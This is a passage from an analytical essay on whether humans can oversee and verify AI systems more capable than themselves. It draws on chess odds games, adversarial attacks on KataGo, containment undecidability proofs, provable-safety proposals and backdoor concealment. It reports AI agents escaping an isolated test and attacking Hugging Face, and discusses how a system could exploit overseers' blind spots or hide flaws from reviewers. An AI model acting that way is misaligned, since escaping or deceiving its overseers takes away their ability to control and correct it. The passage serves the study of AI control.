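| David Navara | a knight | fast | 7–3 |
| Awonder Liang | a knight | fast | 4.5–9.5 |
| Joel Benjamin | a knight | slow | 4.5–3.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | a knight | fast | 2–14 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | a rook | fast | 4.5–9.5 |
| 17 players in Jerusalem | a rook | slow | 9–22 |

Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, and they played nine months apart in 2024. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that in between, the developers replaced a standard network with one specialised for handicap games. An ordinary engine that is a knight down looks for the best move, but even that move loses against perfect play. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that in such games the best move matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that the engine often has to accept an even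 worse position to create chances. The knight was therefore a big enough advantage against the standard network, which had never learned to play from behind, but not against the specialised one nine months later.

Time helped the humans a great deal. Benjamin was 60 and rated 2473, well below Navara and Liang, but he had an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* reports that he won the first two games by closing up the position, lost the fifth after a miscalculation, and played safely for draws at the end. Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, had only three minutes per game plus two seconds a move when he lost to the rook-odds version, as Kaufman recounts in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

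*Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), by Leela Chess Zero's developers, compares slow and fast games at rook odds and estimates that the longer time limit adds about 600 Elo points to the human's performance. It also estimates that a human needs a rating of about 2400 to break even in slow chess with an extra rook, and about 2600 with an extra knight. The knight estimate rests on few games, and Benjamin won with a rating below 2600. If the estimate is roughly right, an extra knight and enough time to think make up for a deficit of over 1,000 points.

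Using the advantage still takes skill. In Jerusalem, no human won with an extra rook unless a computer check rated their play at least 97% accurate, and some players lost with accuracy above 90%. In a later challenge, the engine gave up its queen in return for a knight, a position most players would resign at once. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the engine played more than 400 games against titled players at three minutes plus one second a move, and only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead of it, by 20 to 14.

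An overseer with control of the hardware, inside information and legal authority is in some ways like a chess player with an extra rook. The chess results suggest that such advantages can be enough, especially when the overseer can slow things down. They also suggest that a margin of safety measured against one version of a system may not hold against the next, even if nothing changes on the overseer's side. The analogy is limited because both chess players obey the rules. Leela could not put its missing knight back on the board, but an AI system might find a way to undo its overseer's advantages.

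### Champions with a blind spot

An Elo rating gives each player one number, which implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C. This doesn't always hold in the board game Go. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. The attacking program beat KataGo, and KataGo would easily beat human amateurs, but those amateurs could easily beat the attacking program.

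The attacker won by letting KataGo build a group of stones in a loop, then gradually surrounding the loop from outside. KataGo treats such a group as safe until it is too late to save, and then loses all of it. One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, used the same method to beat KataGo and another top program, Leela Zero. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on a public Go server. In one game against that program, he had loosely surrounded the group by move 133 and captured it about 100 moves later. He also beat the program once after giving it a nine-stone head start, the handicap a master might give a novice.

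KataGo's developer responded by training it on examples of the attack. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that the researchers then retrained their attacker against the December 2023 version of KataGo, and it won 65% of the games with a new variant of the circular trick. After the developer added positions from that attack to the training data, the researchers produced another circular attack that beat the May 2024 version. They thought the extra training had made attacks harder to carry out and perhaps narrowed their range, but it hadn't removed the weakness.

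This is encouraging for people facing a more capable system, because a system with a very large average advantage can still have a weakness that a much weaker player can exploit. But the researchers found this weakness through a search rather than through skill at Go, and they needed a copy of KataGo that they could play against as often as they liked and that kept playing the same way while they searched. A superintelligence might not allow that. It could also run the same kind of search against its overseers, especially if one of them was a trusted AI system with blind spots of its own. Researchers have begun to use Elo ratings for contests between overseers and the systems they oversee, but these ratings summarize average results and would not show this danger.

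### How wide the human range is

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, argues that people misjudge the scale of intelligence because they mostly compare humans with one another, picturing a village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On a scale that also included mice and chimpanzees, he says, those two would be almost at the same point. All human brains share the same basic design, with only small differences between them. If he is right, an AI that improves steadily will seem stupid for a long time, then pass every human in quick succession without slowing down.

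The research group AI Impacts tested whether the range of human ability is narrow by estimating how long machines took to go from the level of a human beginner to better than the best human. This took roughly half a century in chess and about 30 years in Go. At recognising what is in photographs, machines went from matching an untrained person to matching a trained one in about three years. The human range was evidently not narrow in chess or Go. Chess ratings also show this, since a casual player might be rated 1000, which is 1,800 points below Carlsen, while Carlsen is about 1,000 points below the chess program Stockfish.

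A weaker version of Yudkowsky's claim could still be true. People's brains may differ little at birth, even though years of practice produce wide differences in any skill that rewards it. The time AI takes to cross the human range also depends on how much effort goes into the task. Small teams worked on chess for decades, whereas AI developers now spend vast sums on systems meant to do nearly everything. In only 14 months, AI systems went from solving a few of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier to solving nearly all of them. This doesn't measure the time taken to cross the human range, since few people could solve any of those problems and a beginner would score zero, but it shows how quickly AI can go from rarely right to nearly always right.

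In chess, the gap between humans and machines kept growing after machines took the lead. Deep Blue's 3.5 to 2.5 win over Kasparov in 1997 corresponds to a difference of about 60 Elo points, and the gap is now roughly 1,000 points. Oversight methods that work when a system first overtakes its overseer could therefore face a much larger gap later, although the gap in chess took nearly 30 years to grow this much.

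### Limits that would bind any mind

Some problems stay hard at any level of intelligence. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If they doubled every two days, instruments a thousand times more precise would extend a useful forecast by only about ten doublings, or 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only 20 more. A superintelligence would soon face the same limit. The limit applies more to prediction than to action. A pilot can correct for each gust as it comes without having forecast it, and a system with fast reactions could similarly steer a good deal that it could not foresee.

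Computation also has limits. Trying every key to a well-designed cipher takes twice as long for each binary digit added to the key. A machine a million times faster than today's could search keys only 20 binary digits longer in the same time, and modern keys commonly have 128 or more. Most computer scientists believe that many planning and scheduling problems are hard in a similar way, though nobody has proved it. But this difficulty applies to finding exact answers in the worst case. Delivery companies plan good routes without finding the perfect one, and thieves who want an encrypted file usually steal the password instead of searching for the key.

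The need for experiments is probably the most important limit in practice. A drug trial that follows patients for a year takes a year, however fast the researcher thinks. If a project is half thinking and half waiting for results, thinking 100 times faster only makes the project about twice as fast. If it is 90% thinking, the same speedup makes it about nine times as fast. A more capable researcher could also choose better experiments and need fewer of them, or run many at once. Slow experiments would delay a superintelligence a lot in medicine, less in engineering, and hardly at all in mathematics or software, where it could test its ideas on a computer.

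In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that there is a limit to how far human understanding could fall behind, because people are universal explainers who could in principle understand anything that has an explanation. He draws on the theory of computation, in which any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. On his view, no mind could be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees. A superintelligence would have more speed and memory than people, but people could add both by using computers.

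If Deutsch is right, a superintelligence could surpass humans only in speed and memory, not in the quality of its thinking. His argument is weaker than the theorem it resembles. A patient person with enough paper could carry out every step of a superintelligence's program without understanding any of it, so being able to run any computation doesn't guarantee being able to understand any explanation. His argument therefore also depends on the claim that no level of explanation is beyond human minds. The growth of science over a few centuries is some evidence for this claim, but it can't show that the growth will continue without limit.

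Even if an overseer could in principle follow a system's reasoning, doing so may take too long to be practical. If a system thought a million times faster than a person and spent one day on a plan, a person would need over 2,700 years to retrace its reasoning. A good summary might cut that to an afternoon, but the overseer would then have to trust the summary.

### Ability and power

A final objection is that the size of the gap in intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that power, meaning the ability to change the world, matters more. They say people owe their power mostly to their tools, much as in the cultural explanation of human dominance, and that AI can be one more tool. An AI system's power depends on what people connect it to and let it do. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control by limiting both, without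 a breakthrough in alignment.

They also expect the effects of AI to spread slowly. In their scheme, as the legal review journal Jotwell explains it, invention produces a better model, innovation turns it into a useful product, and diffusion gets people and firms to change how they work. Each stage has its own delays. Narayanan points out that AI systems can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering its questions.

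In this essay, a "normal" technology can still bring enormous change, since the category includes electricity. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* notes that Narayanan seems to expect AI to take over many kinds of work, including most of the decisions made by a chief executive like Apple's Tim Cook. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a blogger writing as oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and his co-author are probably closer to right than wrong about the job market of 2035. But she thinks they conclude too quickly from gradual effects that AI is like earlier technologies, since the effects may be gradual only at first. That criticism seems correct, because people can use a slow start to estimate how long they have to prepare, but it is very little evidence of how large the gap will eventually be.

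Events since April 2025 bear on some of their forecasts. The leap in mathematics doesn't count against them, because they allow for rapid invention. They also emphasize the difference between scoring well on a test and working dependably, which fits the fact that OpenAI's agents still need human help with longer research tasks. Their forecast about diffusion covers decades, so less than two years of evidence can't settle it.

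They also predicted, more boldly, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They reasoned that human experts already do such tasks nearly as well as possible. The persuasion prediction has looked less secure since Hackenburg and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI systems had out-persuaded debate champions and professional canvassers. Those results don't clearly refute it, because someone persuaded to give money to charity hasn't necessarily acted against her own interests.

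The incidents of 2026 are harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If an AI system has only the power that people give it, then keeping control means limiting its access. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated, used their ability to get access that nobody had meant to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call the breakout a security failure of a familiar kind, with familiar remedies. Still, ability and power are not separate to the extent that a system can use one to gain the other, so the limits on its access have to be strong enough to withstand its abilities.

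## Predicting a system that reasons better than its observer

People who set limits on an AI system want to know beforehand what it will try to do. A simple argument suggests that they can't know this in detail if the system reasons better than they do. Some researchers have gone further and offered mathematical proofs that nobody can reliably predict, contain or control a superintelligence.

### Vinge's principle

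Vinge first met the problem as a fiction writer. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, he once tried something close to a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. An author can tell readers that a character is a genius, but can't give the character a plan the author can't think of.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* turns this into a general claim. In domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The argument for it is a proof by contradiction, with Deep Blue as the example:

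1. Suppose you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position.
2. You could then play chess by working out what Deep Blue would do in your place and making that move.
3. You would play at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. But Deep Blue plays better than you do, so you can't predict all its moves.

Deep Blue's programmers were weaker chess players than Kasparov, so they could not have known every move it would make against him. When they built a program that played better than they did, they gave up the ability to foresee its play.

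The conclusion applies only to predicting every move exactly. A decent player can guess many of an engine's moves, such as obvious recaptures. If she gets nine in ten right, her chance of predicting all the engine's moves in a 40-move game is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%. The moves she misses will probably include the ones that make the engine stronger than she is.

The argument also assumes that the predictor works without a machine and in a reasonable time. A reader of Arbital's page objected that a person could go through Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person working through one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its computation.

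A more practical exception is to use a machine to make the prediction. Developers can run a second copy of a system, and if the copy receives the same inputs and the software involves no randomness, it will do exactly what the original does. This is useful for testing software, but the developers learn what the system does by watching an equally capable system do it, so they must still be able to judge what they see. Tests also can't completely reproduce the inputs of a system that acts in the world, because those inputs depend on how the world responds.

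A third assumption is that anyone who can predict a move can also make it. This holds in chess, where moving a piece takes no skill, but not in surgery, where a student may know exactly which cut the surgeon will make and be unable to make it herself. Even when no physical skill is needed, a good predictor might not copy the better player. A commenter on the blog post *more on predicting agents* imagines that Alice favours teamwork and Bob favours independence. Each knows what the other will do but thinks their own approach is better, so one of them could predict a superior strategy and still lose to it. Someone who can predict Deep Blue's moves could therefore play as well as Deep Blue, but might choose not to.

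The fourth step of the argument fails for tic-tac-toe. No opponent can be better than a person who already plays perfectly, so supposing that she can predict its moves leads to no contradiction. She might not know which of several equally good corners the opponent will take, but she can draw the game whichever one it takes.

The principle doesn't work in reverse, since a system can be hard to predict without being intelligent. The same blog post suggests measuring the relative intelligence of two agents by which of them can predict the other. In its example, an agent acts according to a polynomial, an expression such as 3x² + 2x, and a predictor tries to match it with other polynomials. The predictor can succeed if its polynomials can include higher powers of x than the agent's, and will usually fail if they can't go as high. But as another commenter pointed out, a true random number generator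 would count as the most intelligent agent under this definition.

### Unknown moves and an expected win

Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win. As they improved it, they became less able to foresee its next move but more confident that it would win. This is an example of Vingean uncertainty, in which an observer cannot predict a more capable agent's actions but is fairly sure of their outcome.

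Arbital explains how this is possible with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. RandomBlue then chooses its moves at random, using your probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and do much better against RandomBlue. A move you thought unlikely is probably just a bad move if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, the program has probably seen something you missed, and your position is worse than you believed.

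So you know that Deep Blue chooses moves because they lead to a win, which your list of probabilities leaves out. Your forecast that it will win is only as good as this knowledge of its goal. If somebody had secretly altered the program to look for the quickest way to lose, you would be just as unable to predict its moves, and your confident forecast of a win would be wrong.

The same reasoning applies to any capable system. Let p be the probability that its goal is the one its developers intended, s the probability that it succeeds if so, and a the probability that the intended outcome happens anyway if the goal is something else. Then

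P(intended outcome) = p × s + (1 − p) × a

Greater capability pushes s towards 1. It may also push a towards 0, because a more capable system with a different goal is better at achieving that goal instead. The result then approaches p. If the developers are 90% sure of the goal, making the system ever more capable leaves them about 90% sure of the outcome, and in the remaining cases they face a very capable system working towards something else. For a chess program, p is close to 1 because its programmers wrote the goal into the code. Developers who train a system by rewarding good behaviour can't check its goal by reading the code, so they can take little reassurance from Vingean uncertainty.

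Arbital suggests two ways to predict what a system will do without knowing its goal. One is to look at what its past actions achieved and expect more of the same. This fails if two different goals would have led to the same results so far, as the desires for sex and for children often did before contraception. The other is to look for means that would serve many different goals. If people found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, they could guess that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. An overseer could likewise expect a superintelligence to pursue the usual instrumental goals, such as gaining resources and staying switched on. That prediction is worrying, but it could help the overseer prepare safeguards without knowing how the system would pursue those goals.

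Bostrom also doubted that a world run by superintelligences would be entirely unpredictable. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes a comment in which he expected such a civilisation to spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought competing systems would follow the logic of economics, and that people might predict much more from the values of whoever created the first superintelligence. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics would rule out some possibilities. Physical limits are the firmest basis for a forecast, since they hold whatever the system's goals are. Predicting from the creators' values works only if the creators pass those values on to the system, and much of the concern about superintelligence is that they may fail to.

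Developers face Vingean uncertainty whenever they approve the design of a system more capable than themselves, and so would an AI system that designed its own successor. Reasoning about such a system without knowing its exact future actions is called Vingean reflection. The designer can't show that the successor will take a particular safe action, so it has to show something about all the actions the successor might take, such as that each will pass a certain test first.

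Researchers have made limited progress in formalizing this mathematically. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that standard decision theory assumes agents already know every logical consequence of what they believe. Such an agent would know exactly what its successor would do, so the problem doesn't arise in the theory. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb creates another difficulty. It implies that a consistent formal system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so an agent that trusts its successor simply because both reason by the same rules falls into contradiction. Existing results apply to restricted kinds of agent, such as ones that accept any option above a set standard instead of looking for the best.

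### Strategies people did not think of

To predict a system, an overseer would at least need to know what options it has. A system is cognitively uncontainable if people can't foresee all the strategies it might use. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* distinguishes a strong form, in which the system knows facts that people don't, so they couldn't recognise that a strategy would succeed even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the 11th century would understand cooling a house by running river water over nearby surfaces, but couldn't tell from an unexplained sketch of an air conditioner that it would work. An overseer in the same position could read a system's whole plan and still not know what the plan would do.

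A system can also surprise people without being more capable than them. A program that is worse than people overall might search among options that people rarely consider. According to Arbital, most stories about algorithms doing surprising things are examples of this.

The options a system considers limit how far it can surprise an observer. A chess engine in a lost position will not upset the board or bribe the arbiter, because its program chooses among legal moves and has no representation of the table or the arbiter. An observer may have no idea which move the engine will make, but can be almost certain that it will be legal.

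A system might still win by sabotaging its opponent, as Arbital warned about tic-tac-toe. But it would have to know about the world outside the game and search for actions there, and Deep Blue did neither. A general AI agent does both to some extent, as OpenAI's agents showed when they got out of a supposedly isolated test. The limit therefore protects well against a narrow system but much less against the kind that might become a superintelligence.

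Confidence in a prediction should also depend on how well people understand the domain. According to Arbital, even an arbitrarily capable agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, because people know the rules of chemistry and why they hold. Human psychology is more complicated, and people keep discovering surprising ways to exploit it. So an overseer can be more confident that a system won't get through a wall than that it won't persuade a guard to let it past.

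### The proof that containment is undecidable

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, use the theory of computation to show that no program could reliably decide whether a superintelligence would do harm. They argue that prediction is therefore limited by more than a lack of imagination.

Their proof starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some program always finishes with the right answer. Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable. Suppose a program called Halt could solve it. Somebody could then write a second program that gives Halt its own code and does the opposite of what Halt predicts, running forever if Halt predicts that it will stop and stopping otherwise. Halt would be wrong about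 this program, so Halt can't exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues treat a superintelligent machine as a program R whose input D is the state of the world and whose output acts on the world. The machine is containable if some control strategy blocks it when it would harm people and allows it to act otherwise. The proof then runs as follows:

1. A control strategy needs a procedure Harm(R, D). It must always finish, and answer "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" if not. Suppose it exists.
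2. Take any program T and input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), which first runs T on I in isolation and then runs HarmHumans, a short routine that injures somebody.
3. If T stops on I, HaltHarm reaches the second instruction and does harm. If T runs forever, HaltHarm never gets there and is harmless.
4. Asking Harm about HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops on I, for every possible T and I.
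5. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

This shows that no procedure can judge every program. To apply it to a superintelligence, they also assume that such a system could run any program on any input, because both the system and the state of the world are arbitrarily complex. Checking the superintelligence would then require checking every program it might run, so they conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem. They accept that approximate methods might still work, but with an error rate that could be small but never zero.

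### What the proof leaves open

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that overseers only need to judge the program they intend to run, not every possible program. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Anyone can see what a program will do if it only prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, and engineers have proved much more complicated software correct.

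Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this, which is why they assumed that a superintelligence might run any program. CSER replies that developers could build a system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people carry out the ones that serve some purpose, and even a very capable AI would have little reason to do otherwise. I think this answers the claim of mathematical impossibility, but as CSER acknowledges, it doesn't make such a system predictable in practice.

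The definition of containment is also stricter than an overseer needs. It requires the control strategy to allow every harmless action as well as block every harmful one. A cautious overseer could run only the programs she can prove safe. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but it implies that she will sometimes refuse a harmless program. If she refuses too many, she loses the benefit of the system.

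An example that Alfonseca and colleagues used has since become evidence for the opposing view. It involves Turing machines, very simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. A "busy beaver" is a machine that does the most before stopping, among all those with a given number of internal states. In 2021, researchers still did not know whether about 40 of the five-state machines ever stop, and Alfonseca and colleagues suggested that judging a superintelligence would be even harder.

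An online collaboration, most of whose members had no academic position, has settled all the five-state cases. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a proof that establishes whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops. The longest-running machine that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. The collaborators wrote programs that could each decide a large family of machines, and dealt with the last 13 machines individually. In 1990 a researcher had predicted that nobody would ever prove this result.

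The work also shows that considering one particular program doesn't guarantee that we can tell whether it stops. Whether some six-state machines stop seems to depend on very hard mathematics. Another machine, with 25 states, stops if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Mathematicians have been trying since 1742 to prove this conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. An overseer therefore needs a program designed to be easy to analyse.

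Real computers have limited memory, so the halting problem is decidable for them in principle. A computer with n bits of memory and no outside input has only 2^n possible states, so it must eventually either halt or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. But 300 bits already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so waiting for a repeat isn't practical. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes requiring AI systems to stop after a finite number of steps and building them from operations already proved to be aligned. A program can do something terrible and then stop, so safety would depend mostly on the proofs about the operations.

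In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies that a finite machine that can rewrite itself might turn into any other finite machine. He accepts that people could verify one fixed system at one moment, but argues that no algorithm can always tell from this whether the system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. Lasting guarantees, on his argument, are therefore possible only for systems whose behavior has stopped changing. This is again a result about all possible systems and modifications. Developers could freeze a system between checks, or accept only changes that come with a new proof, but either rule would slow the system's improvement and might put them behind a less careful competitor.

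Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, which extends the halting result to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. They use it to argue that people might not even be able to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that the theorem covers only the relation between a program's inputs and outputs, while intelligence and safety may also depend on how a machine gets its answer. For example, a machine could write a secret in its memory, erase it and then give the same harmless output as a machine that never wrote it. Anyone watching the memory would still learn the secret. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether containment is decidable, though he suspects it isn't. His objection affects the HaltHarm proof less, because that proof doesn't rely on Rice's theorem as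 long as running T is harmless.

The proof doesn't depend on intelligence, which is its most important feature for the capability gap. The program T can be arbitrarily simple, and the theorem would still apply if the overseer were a superintelligence and the system were a spreadsheet. A web browser comes close to meeting the assumption about running any program, since it runs whatever code a website sends it. Browser makers therefore restrict what that code can access.

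Alfonseca and colleagues similarly note that nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in a nuclear war, yet people open apps every day without worrying. The researchers doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable because of what such a system could do, but undecidability gives no further reason for it.

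### Legg's theorem

Shane Legg's 2006 paper *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* proves a different kind of limit, on programs that predict the next digit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Legg shows that any predictor able to learn every sequence up to complexity n must itself have a complexity of at least roughly n.

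The proof starts with any predictor and constructs a sequence to defeat it. Each digit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses from the digits so far, so the predictor is wrong every time. The program that generates this sequence consists of the predictor and a few extra lines, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence up to complexity n, this sequence must be more complex than n. The predictor's complexity must therefore be at least n, minus a small constant for the extra lines.

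This implies that no simple predictor can predict everything well, which seems to support Vinge's principle. But it is another result about all sequences up to a certain complexity, and Legg shows that individual sequences can be much easier to predict. For example, a program that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in endless zeros, however complicated its beginning.

Legg also shows that a short predictor with unlimited computing time can learn to predict any sequence whose first n digits a program can generate in fewer than 2^n steps, once n is large. The output of any practical AI system, treated as a fixed sequence, would easily meet this condition, because a system that took exponentially longer over each digit would soon all but stop. The obstacle to predicting such systems is therefore computing time, not the complexity of the predictor. Legg's predictor tries every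 program up to a certain length, so its next guess after 100 digits could take more than 10^60 steps.

### Yampolskiy's claim that nobody can control AI

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's proof that superintelligence is unpredictable essentially applies the Deep Blue argument to decisions of every kind. He accepts that statistical forecasts could still do better than chance and that people can often predict the overall result, but he concludes that unpredictability will always make "100% safe AI" impossible.

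In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) extends this from prediction to control. He argues that people can make AI safer but never completely safe, and that this isn't good enough when humanity's survival is at stake. He also criticizes researchers for working on the control problem for years without first showing that it can be solved. He grants that people can verify and fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe, but he examines the question using the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself.

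Choosing the hardest case makes sense when looking for a solution, because a method that worked there would also work in easier cases. It is less suitable for proving that no solution exists. If people can't control a superintelligence that can rewrite itself without limit, they might still control one that lacks that ability, and they could decide to build only that kind. Yampolskiy expects people to face the hardest case eventually as technology advances, but that is a forecast about competition and politics.

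Yampolskiy also moves too quickly from "not completely safe" to "not safe enough". No aircraft or power station is completely safe, and engineers ask how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do. If the damage could include human extinction, the acceptable probability would have to be extremely low. But a one-in-a-billion risk and a one-in-ten risk both fall short of complete safety, and a proof that some risk will always remain doesn't establish how large that risk is. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's warning that anyone who calls safe AI impossible is making a claim about every possible design for a mind. Yudkowsky, who is himself pessimistic about AI, seems right on this point.

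### Running only systems with proofs of safety

If the impossibility results leave room for proofs about particular systems, developers could run only systems that have such proofs. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed this in 2023 in *Provably Safe Systems*. They suggested that powerful AI should do the hard work of writing programs and finding proofs that the programs meet human requirements. People would then need only a simple, trusted program to check the proofs, as mathematicians already do for some theorems, and special hardware could block any code without a valid proof. Nobody would have to predict the system's behavior in detail, because the proof would cover everything it could do.

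David Dalrymple and colleagues set out the parts of such a scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces evidence that, if the world model is accurate, the system meets the specification. Ideally this evidence is a full proof, but it might be a bound on the probability of failure.

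Alfonseca and colleagues argue that existing verification methods work only for restricted programs and inputs, as in train scheduling. They think people will want a superintelligence for problems such as epidemics and poverty, where its input would be the state of the whole world. Better tools might reduce the problem of scale, but it is less clear how they could help people decide what to prove.

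The undecidability proof avoids this difficulty by assuming an exact definition of harm. Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether it counts as harm to insult people, lie to them or trespass on their property. Leben adds that almost any action could lead to harm, so a machine also needs a threshold for how likely the harm must be before it counts. Without one, it could hardly do anything. A threshold isn't enough either, since most medicines harm some of the people who take them and doctors still prescribe them.

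The world model is a problem even when the specification is clear. Engineers could prove that a drone's software never lets its measured altitude fall below 50 metres. But the drone's actual altitude also depends on the altimeter, the weather and anyone who interferes with the signal, and the proof covers these only if the model describes them correctly. The model would have to be most complete for a superintelligence, which might find a way to affect the world that the model omits. The strong form of cognitive uncontainability would then reappear as a gap in the model.

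Proofs are most promising for narrow requirements about things people can describe exactly. Engineers could prove that an airlock's software never unlocks both doors at once, and the guarantee would hold however clever the system that wrote it was. Nobody knows how to write an equally exact requirement that an economic policy do no harm. A superintelligence could supply a policy with a valid proof that it met the specification, and people might find out only afterwards what the specification left out.

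## Checking answers one could not have produced

An overseer who can't predict what a more capable system will do may still be able to judge the result. A weak chess player can confirm a checkmate she didn't see coming, and most people can recognise the right answer to a riddle they failed to solve. Whether this would work with a superintelligence depends partly on the kind of answer and partly on what the system has learned about the people who check its answers.

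### Why checking can be easier than finding

Suppose someone asks which two whole numbers larger than 1 multiply to give 1,022,117. The obvious method is to divide by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first 168 primes fail. The 169th is 1009, which goes in exactly 1013 times. Anyone given the answer can confirm it with a single multiplication.

The gap between the work of factoring a number and the work of checking the factors gets much bigger for longer numbers. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing on one processor core. A laptop can multiply the two factors in a tiny fraction of a second. If a superintelligence gave the factors of a 600-digit number, its overseer could check them just as easily without knowing how it had found them.

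NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate, a piece of evidence that a computer can check in a reasonable time. "Reasonable" here means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Whether a Sudoku grid has a solution is one such question. Finding the solution may take many false starts, but checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated digits in the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and confirming that the printed clues are unchanged.

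Nobody has proved that any NP question takes far longer to solve than to check. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed that a model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how slow any method for solving an NP problem called 3-SAT must be. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of "yes" or "no" for each of a set of variables would satisfy a list of conditions. Inc. Russia reports that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped to formulate the hypothesis, are examining the proof with Ryan Williams of MIT. If the proof is right, finding solutions is easier than experts had assumed, though possibly still much harder than checking them. An overseer would be no worse off, because she relies on solutions being quick to check, however long they take to find.

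A more serious restriction is that the definition covers only "yes" answers. If a system claims that a van can visit 50 towns in under 3,000 kilometres, the route is the certificate, and she can check it by adding up the distances. If the system claims that no such route exists, there may be no short certificate to check. She can therefore confirm that a proposed route is short, but perhaps not that it is the shortest. Many of the claims an overseer would most like to check are also claims that something does not exist, such as a safer design for a power station or a way for an attacker to get into a network.

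### Answers with no short check

Chess shows how quickly the work of verifying an answer can grow. To confirm that White can force checkmate in three moves, an overseer has to consider every reply Black could make. Black replies twice, so with about 30 legal moves each time there are up to 30 × 30 = 900 lines of play. A forced mate in ten allows nine replies and up to 30⁹ lines, which is about 20 trillion. Most strong moves don't force mate and only make a win more likely. Strategy in business or war is even harder to verify, because rivals aren't limited to a short list of legal moves.

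People can check some results only by waiting. If a system recommends changing pension rules to raise employment in 20 years' time, its overseers will have to wait 20 years to see the result, and even then it will be mixed up with the effects of everything else that has happened. Until then they can judge only by evidence such as whether the argument seems sensible and whether the first year's figures look good. If the action is irreversible, they will learn the result too late for it to be of much use.

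Hidden flaws are hard to find because the person who made them may have planned for the check. In 2024 someone using the name Jia Tan, who had spent more than two years as a helpful volunteer on a compression program called XZ Utils, added a concealed way to break into computers that used it. Jia Tan put part of the code in files that looked like test data. The code reached early versions of several Linux systems before Andres Freund, an engineer who was not reviewing XZ Utils, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second too long and investigated.

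One successful break-in is a short proof that a program is insecure. There may be no short proof that a program is secure, because security is a claim about every possible input, and the general problem is undecidable for the same reason as containment. Reviewers manage in practice because most flaws are accidental and of a familiar type. A superintelligence that wanted to conceal a flaw could choose an unfamiliar one, and the reviewers' record with accidental flaws would be little evidence of whether they could find it.

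### How Lean checks a proof

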